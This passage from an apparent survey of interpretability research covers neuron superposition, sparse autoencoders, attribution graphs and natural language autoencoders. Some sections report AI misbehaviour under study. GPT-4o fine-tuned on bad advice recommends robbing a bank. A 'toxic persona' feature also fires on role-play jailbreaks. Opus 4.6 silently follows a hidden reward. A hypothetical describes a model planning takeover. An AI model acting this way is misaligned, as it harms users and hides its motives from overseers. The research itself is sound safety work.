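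Cammarata's objection to the car circuit as an example of superposition is that no later neuron reads the car back out. Superposition requires such a neuron, because spreading a feature over several neurons stores it only if the network can recover it. He now considers the circuit a case of ordinary generalisation and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. In passages quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, he adds that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Such a neuron could easily look like a dog detector mixed with a car detector.

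His alternative is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond during training to cases related to its original trigger, and then to cases related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its triggers were unrelated.

The two explanations make different predictions about small networks. If superposition is occurring, a network with too few neurons should combine unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones learned broader concepts instead, with one neuron representing many kinds of car, for example.

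Cammarata also reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size. If so, a shortage of neurons cannot have made the original layer confusing. However, this depends on his own judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret. The improved network is also a different network, so it offers only indirect evidence about what the original's neurons were doing. He also retrained the original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, which he says grew into nearby concepts.

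### Counting neurons with one main job

Cammarata extends the argument to language models. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and they do not yet understand another 2–4%.

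He also looked at a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reports his estimate that about 70% have one main meaning. Chance would usually shift a result from a sample this size by no more than about four percentage points, and the definition of "one main meaning" affects it far more.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds to the Titanic, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. His tools also made some related activations look unrelated. The Titanic neuron sometimes activated where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it only looked at the preceding text. He advises against treating the percentages as precise, and says he included them because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

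A different method can give a very different count. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break down what activates a neuron into single conditions, then groups similar ones. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a basic version of the method found about five groups per neuron on average. Cammarata might count several of these groups as offshoots of one job.

News coverage often compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7%, which came from an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023. The three figures measure different things:

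| | 2023 project | GPT-2 XL audit | Qwen3-32B audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neurons | Neurons | Neuron poles |
| What counts | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure | One main meaning | One main job, often with related offshoots |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the whole difference between 1.7% and 70% must come from better tools and a different criterion. The 90% figure also comes from a different model and counts poles instead of neurons. Counting poles separately makes a high score easier to reach, because a neuron with one meaning for positive values and another for negative ones counts as two clean poles instead of one neuron with two meanings. Mowshowitz, who considers the work a solid contribution, also says this was not an "apples-to-apples jump".

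Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (IBTimes UK, 2026). He thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Nanda and Cammarata could agree on everything that excites a neuron and still disagree on whether to call it one meaning. They could test a description of the neuron by using it to predict the neuron's response to new inputs. If "V shape" predicts the response to a folded napkin or an arrowhead better than "cats and cars" does, it is the better description.

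Nanda's other objection would remain even if Cammarata's percentages were right. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers could understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together contribute to a plan to take over the world. A list of what each neuron means would not reveal such combinations. Researchers would have to study how later parts of the network use these combinations, as the argument from downstream use does for curves.

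The claims about language models also still need independent review. Cammarata says a companion paper will cover larger models, including Kimi K3, in more detail. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball is hopeful about the essay but acknowledges that Cammarata may be right about his finding but wrong about what it means.

### Evidence that could prove a label wrong

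Olah and colleagues want interpretability to resemble a natural science, in which researchers make falsifiable claims about a particular network and accept a claim about a feature when several independent kinds of evidence support it. For example, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights are changed. If a curve detector works as they describe, setting the positive weights on one half of the arc to zero should weaken its response to curves on that side.

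The evidence for curve detectors is strong by this standard because the methods have different weaknesses. Photographs of clocks could mislead someone who relies on dataset examples, but not someone who tests the neuron with a drawing of a bare arc or inspects its weights.

Agreement between methods is less reassuring when they are all used to test the same idea, because there may be a better one that nobody has thought of. For 4e:55, feature visualisation and photographs both seemed to support "cats and cars", and one of the original authors did not propose a V shape until six years later.

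The standard also applies to one feature at a time. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the ten curve detectors in a week, but spent months on them. Their findings explain how InceptionV1 detects curves, but not how it decides that a photograph shows a clock.

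## Replacing neurons with learned features

Cammarata now thinks that polysemantic neurons are rare, but many other researchers have stopped using neurons as the unit of analysis. Instead, they train a second network to find directions in activation space that are easier to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company used this method in October 2023 to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Within two years, researchers were applying it to commercial models.

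### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers run the model on millions of tokens and collect the activations at one place, such as the residual stream at a middle layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. As Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, set out, the SAE takes each activation vector h and computes

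z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder (the first line) turns h into a much longer vector z, and the function σ sets most of z's entries to zero. Each remaining entry gives the strength of one learned feature. The decoder (the second line) multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. The directions are the columns of W_dec, and together they form the dictionary.

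Training adjusts the SAE's weights to make this loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by α, that grows with the total strength of the active features. In a popular variant called TopK, the SAE keeps only the k largest entries of z.

Example:

Suppose the activation vector h has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for legal text and (−0.6, −0.8) for poetry. For simplicity, the encoder multiplies h by these same directions and replaces negative results with zero, b_enc and b_dec are zero, and α is 0.1.

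For h = (2, 3), the encoder computes 2 for French, 3 for legal text and −3.6 for poetry, which becomes 0. The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3). The error is zero, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

The same vector also equals 5 × French + 7 × legal text + 5 × poetry. This reconstruction is just as exact, but its penalty is 0.1 × 17 = 1.7. With more directions than dimensions, every vector has infinitely many exact descriptions, and the penalty favours the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum.

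For h = (−2.2, −4.6), only the poetry feature is active, with a strength of 5. The reconstruction is (−3, −4), which differs from h by (0.8, −0.6). The squared error is 1, and the loss is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

### Labels and steering

Training produces features without names, so researchers choose a label such as "French" by looking at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and at the output tokens that its direction makes more likely. Large dictionaries have far too many features for people to label, so a language model usually writes the labels. Another language model can then score a label by using it to guess which passages activate the feature.

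A label describes when a feature is active. To test what the feature does, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to the activations:

h_new = h + s × d

If the label is "sarcasm", a positive s should make the model's text more sarcastic, and a negative s should make it less so.

### From features to attribution graphs

A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using sparse features in place of neurons. It therefore approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE describes activations without explaining how the model computed them.

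Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, developed at Anthropic, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_l is the residual stream at layer l, the features a_l and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ_l are

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_(1→l) a_1 + D_(2→l) a_2 + ... + D_(l→l) a_l

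E_l is the encoder of layer l, and D_(k→l) is the decoder from layer k to layer l. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.

Swapping every MLP for its reconstruction gives a replacement model. The largest one for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose these prompts to exclude very easy predictions.

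To explain a particular answer, researchers need a replacement that matches the original model more closely. For each prompt, they calculate the difference between each reconstructed MLP output and the real one, then add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and layer normalisation at their original values. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. This method guarantees the match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

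Fixing these parts makes the input to each feature a simple sum. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths from s to t.

Example:

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 6 from features for Texas, 3 from features that promote capital cities, and −1 from an error node, which stands for one of the added constants. The "Austin" feature's total input is 8, mostly from the Texas features.

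An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens through the features to the output. It can have millions of edges. Removing the least influential parts leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then manually group features with related meanings into "supernodes".

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

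In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps but also uses some shortcut reasoning.

The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested it on the original by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their usual values:

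- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those that promote a capital. The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged.
- Suppressing the features that promote a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital.

They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state in an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce California's capital.

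The effects on other features are weaker evidence than they appear, because the intervention holds part of the network at its altered values and some effects in that part agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. They chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

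### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the gap comes from reconstruction errors. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. Error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there. The model refused a request for malware with scrambled spelling, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

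Attention causes a different problem, because the graphs show what information it moves but not why. One prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to features that are active after "(B)" in the question, but it doesn't show the more interesting step of how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

The graphs also show only active features by default, which can leave out part of an explanation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names suppress. To explain why the model makes up an answer about a person, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

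Labels cause errors too, even in arithmetic, where researchers can check every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues tested all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" from text examples alone, but it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Interventions confirmed the main paths for 36 + 59 but not every detail. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should likewise have given 92, but the answer was 91.

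Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the local replacement model resembles the original by making the same changes in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable about neighbouring steps than about a long chain.

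Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations.

### From harmful answers to a persona feature

In the Dallas example, researchers already had a good idea of the steps to look for. Learned features can also suggest an explanation that nobody had in mind, as they did for emergent misalignment.

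Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper that builds on this work, notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The educational control suggests that flawed code alone is not enough to cause the effect, and that the apparent reason for writing it matters.

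Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). (They are not the Wang and colleagues who traced the IOI circuit.) They also generated wrong advice in response to 6,000 requests in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in any one area made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct advice did not. For example, after training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

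For 44 test prompts, the misalignment score was the share of answers that showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect does not depend on removing safety training.

To look for a cause inside the model, Wang and colleagues:

1. trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations at its middle layer, using part of the data from its initial training;
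2. measured how active each feature was on the test prompts before and after fine-tuning;
3. took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, averaged over nine misaligned models;
4. steered GPT-4o with each of them, and kept the 10 that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent;
5. read the passages that activated these 10 features most strongly.

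The most powerful of the ten is the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions) that tell the model to play a role. Steering GPT-4o towards the feature produced answers like those of a comically evil character. Steering fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

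Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas from its initial training text. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the personas that would give such answers, and the model then shows those personas' other behaviour too.

The ten features were chosen for their steering effects, so their ability to cause misalignment is not a separate finding. The results on mixed training data are more persuasive, because the toxic persona feature's activity rose before the misalignment score did. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the score stayed at zero until the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

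Steering with this single feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case, because they knew which behaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

Two papers examine where the persona comes from. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a group of persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning and compares it with random groups of the same size. This helps distinguish a cause that was already in the model from a description of what fine-tuning changed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used SAEs on four openly available models. Steering with single features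 raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones close to their original rates. They also searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) finds that larger SAEs contain some features that smaller ones missed, but also others that resemble features in the smaller ones. If an SAE found the model's true features, a larger dictionary should only add the missing ones. A second SAE, trained on the first one's directions, can also break them down into interpretable parts. The paper concludes that the choice of dictionary size is subjective.

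Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in their transcoders. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had more specific features. A general feature can also develop gaps where specific ones take over. For example, a feature for US cities may not be active for New York and Los Angeles because they have their own features.

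The usual response is practical. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* recommends trying autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand, but acknowledge that this takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Either approach may give a useful description, but its units depend partly on the researcher's choices.

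### Dictionaries from different random starts

An SAE's training starts from random weights set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart in the other SAE.

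Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained in separate runs on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the features that appeared in only one SAE were still easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature won't necessarily appear in another run. SAEs trained with the penalty on total activity overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

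Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and found that a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and dictionary size, and compared only the decoder directions.

They also found that the unstable features matter less. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

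Although the individual directions changed from run to run, the unstable features as a group covered much the same part of activation space.

Example:

Suppose a model represents something as a point in a plane. One SAE might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. Positive combinations of the directions in either set can reach every point in the plane. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the SAEs would have no features in common by the 0.7 standard.

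This is a good reason to doubt that unstable features are just noise. It also means researchers should be careful about treating one of these directions as a separate concept in the model.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, then tested how well the labels identified the tokens that activate each feature.

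In many settings, especially with the larger models, trained and random networks had similar label scores, and often similar reconstruction scores too. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model random embeddings that changed each time a word occurred, and the label scores fell to about chance. The test can therefore produce low scores, but it does not reliably detect whether a network has learned anything.

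One possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, since most words and topics are absent from most passages. A random network may preserve enough of this structure for an SAE to find features for particular words. These features could faithfully describe what little the random network does.

Features in the later layers of the trained models tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, whereas features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. Heap and colleagues do not claim that all SAE features are artefacts. They recommend comparing results with a random network and measuring how abstract the features are. Steering is also a useful check, because a random network has no sensible behaviour to steer.

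### Comparison with simpler methods

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs, despite their imperfections, helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

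Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on other tasks, such as finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods gave similar results. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a pattern in which SAEs seemed to have an advantage until the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. The two studies share some authors, so they are not entirely independent.

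These results are strong evidence against using an SAE when researchers already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples. They are less relevant to searching for something unknown, because researchers must choose a property before they can train a probe to detect it. Wang and colleagues had no label for a "toxic persona" before they found it with the SAE, and they report faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out such uses.

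Anthropic still uses SAEs to investigate safety-related behaviour, but the June edition of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes practical difficulties. Even a short conversation can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or wording. One experiment trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole message. An AI judge preferred its features as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. However, they were enough to pick the right message out of ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features.

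### Predicting which features steer

Two features can have almost the same label and very different effects. In the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two of the active features seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other made no difference.

The researchers then looked at which later features each one connects to. The feature that changed the answer connects to features for naming colours, while the other connects to features for hex codes, which represent colours as numbers in web design. When they asked the model for the hex code of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

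To see whether these connections help more generally, they collected 10 groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature steered the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
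|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Passages and favoured output tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

The passages that researchers normally use to label a feature worked barely better than guessing. Connections to later features helped, but the best score was still far from 0. The experiment was small, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary.

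### When the standards disagree

Researchers trust learned features most when they reconstruct the model's activations well, have readable labels and change the model's behaviour as those labels suggest. Features can meet one of these standards without meeting the others, because training optimizes only for reconstruction and sparsity.

A small reconstruction error can remove something important. In the example with French, legal text and poetry, the SAE replaced (−2.2, −4.6) with (−3, −4). A later part of the model that reads the direction (0.8, −0.6) would get 1 from the original vector and 0 from the reconstruction.

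A feature can also steer a model without having a clear meaning. One of the ten features Wang and colleagues selected has no better description than miscellaneous fiction and narration. Steering can also push activations well beyond their usual range, so the output may change through later components that would not respond to the feature at ordinary strengths.

More than one dictionary may meet all these standards. The switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento" supports the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a representation of the state. But Lindsey and colleagues swapped whole groups of features they had assembled by hand, so the result does not establish that the model divides "Texas" into those particular features.

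## Describing internal states in words

After researchers find a feature, a person or a language model gives it a short label, such as "Texas" or "toxic persona". Several newer methods turn an activation directly into words. These descriptions are much easier to read than a list of numbers, but they can be fluent and still false, so researchers need a way to check them against the model.

### Labelling neurons automatically

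Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons in 2023, in the project behind the 1.7% figure for GPT-2 XL. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model looks at passages that activate a neuron and writes a label, such as "boats".
2. A second model gets only the label and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. Researchers call this simulation.
3. The simulation score measures how well the predictions match the real activations, for instance by their correlation.

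Example:

Suppose a neuron's activations on "the old ferry docked" are 0, 0, 6 and 2. The second model predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0 from the label "boats". The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is about 0.94, although the prediction omits the weaker response to "docked".

The score can't distinguish a correct label from one that usually applies to the same text. Suppose a neuron responds to question marks but is labeled "the end of a question". The label would score well on edited prose but fail on chat messages, where people often leave out the question mark. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) note that Bills and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

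### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to accept another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. The activations come from one particular text, whereas a neuron's label has to cover many texts. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in December 2025, building on earlier models of this kind.

To train an oracle, researchers need activations for which they already know the answer. For example, they might instruct the target model to act as a pirate, save its activations, and ask the oracle what role the model is playing. The usual training objective is to minimise

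L = −log p(correct answer | question, activations)

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that Karvonen and colleagues got better answers by first training the oracle to reconstruct the text the activations came from.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that researchers can only train an oracle on questions they can already answer. Nobody has a large set of activations with labels for a model's hidden goals, so an answer about a hidden goal relies on the oracle generalising from easier questions. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it could guess "pirate" from activations that only represent ships and treasure. Even when an answer is correct, the model may not use the information the oracle found, a limitation that also applies to successful probes.

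### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs no labelled answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, build an NLA from two modified copies of the target model:

- The **verbaliser** receives an activation in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt. It then writes a description a few short paragraphs long.
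- The **reconstructor** has only the layers up to the one under study. It receives the description and computes an activation from it.

If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions.

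This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable English or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this style.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

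If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The summaries alone gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6–0.8.

In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the first apparent cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

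Researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's description suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words, put both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

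The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, a system prompt offered a reward for even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, odd answers became much more common, more so than when they steered with a random vector.

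### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model has just processed. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

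The researchers also checked whether the two parts of the NLA shared a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence that the information is mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Claims about what the model is planning are much harder to check than claims about the text, which anyone can read. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) therefore designed tests in which the researchers know the answer. They trained their NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper.

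One test covers things a model may have inferred but does not report, such as an essay author's native language. Qwen3-8B usually identified these more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the NLA for such questions.

Another test is whether the NLA's description shows why the model made a mistake. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. If the model answered the last question incorrectly, Bazzani and Mossing removed the square to find out whether it had caused the error. An AI judge then had to determine from the description whether the square was the cause. Scores rose during the first 100 training steps but did not improve over the next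 400, or with any of the changes Bazzani and Mossing made to the method.

Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. Karvonen and colleagues found that several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

On two other tests, about mathematical methods and the period of a book, scores fell after early training while reconstruction kept improving. An extra reward for true claims made the descriptions much more accurate about the text, but when Bazzani and Mossing applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

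### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the Jacobian lens, a method that produces a ranked list of words instead of a sentence. For each layer, it estimates how a small change to the residual stream would affect the model's current or later output.

The Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues calculate it from the residual stream at one layer to the final layer, and average it over word positions and 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. For an activation h, the lens gives

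softmax(W norm(Jh))

where W is the matrix that the model normally uses to score tokens and "norm" is its usual rescaling step. Averaging over many texts is meant to identify what an activation generally disposes the model to say, as opposed to its effect in one particular sentence.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the activations in its middle layers can be read as "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction, which the researchers can use to both read and change the activation. They measure how strongly "spider" and "ant" are present, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

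Example:

Suppose the directions for "spider" and "ant" are at right angles and have length 1. If the activation measures 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", the swap changes these to 1 and 5.

After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar intermediate step, swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

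The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, as expected if the model identifies the animal before it recalls the number of legs.

The researchers also tested whether the lens directions matter more than others that represent the same concept. For 90 prompts, they found a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens and split it in two. One part was a combination of a few lens directions and typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance. Swapping this part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions, its success rate fell to 6%.

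However, the model does not necessarily use every word on the list for its current task. Sonnet 4.5 had "Spanish" on its list while working with a Spanish passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name the wrong language, and changed its example of an author who wrote in the passage's language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

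### What the workspace claim covers

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory proposes that many specialised processes run separately in the brain, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that other processes can use.

They make the functional claim that a small set of representations, accounting for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations, is available for the model to report, hold in mind on request and use in many kinds of reasoning. When they removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions that require an intermediate step fell to almost zero, but performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed.

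The claim does not cover:

- **Subjective experience.** Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has any.
- **The full structure that the theory describes in the brain.** Information in a transformer moves through the layers in one direction, without the feedback loops that the theory relies on. The experiments also do not establish that the rest of the network consists of separate specialised processes.
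- **Everything the model might be planning.** A well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass these representations, so the researchers do not consider monitoring them sufficient for safety.

The lens can only name concepts that have a single token, and a list such as "spider, legs, eight" does not show how the concepts are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, discussed the work with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic over several rounds. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report that the paper describing it was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions.

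### Identifying a state without explaining it

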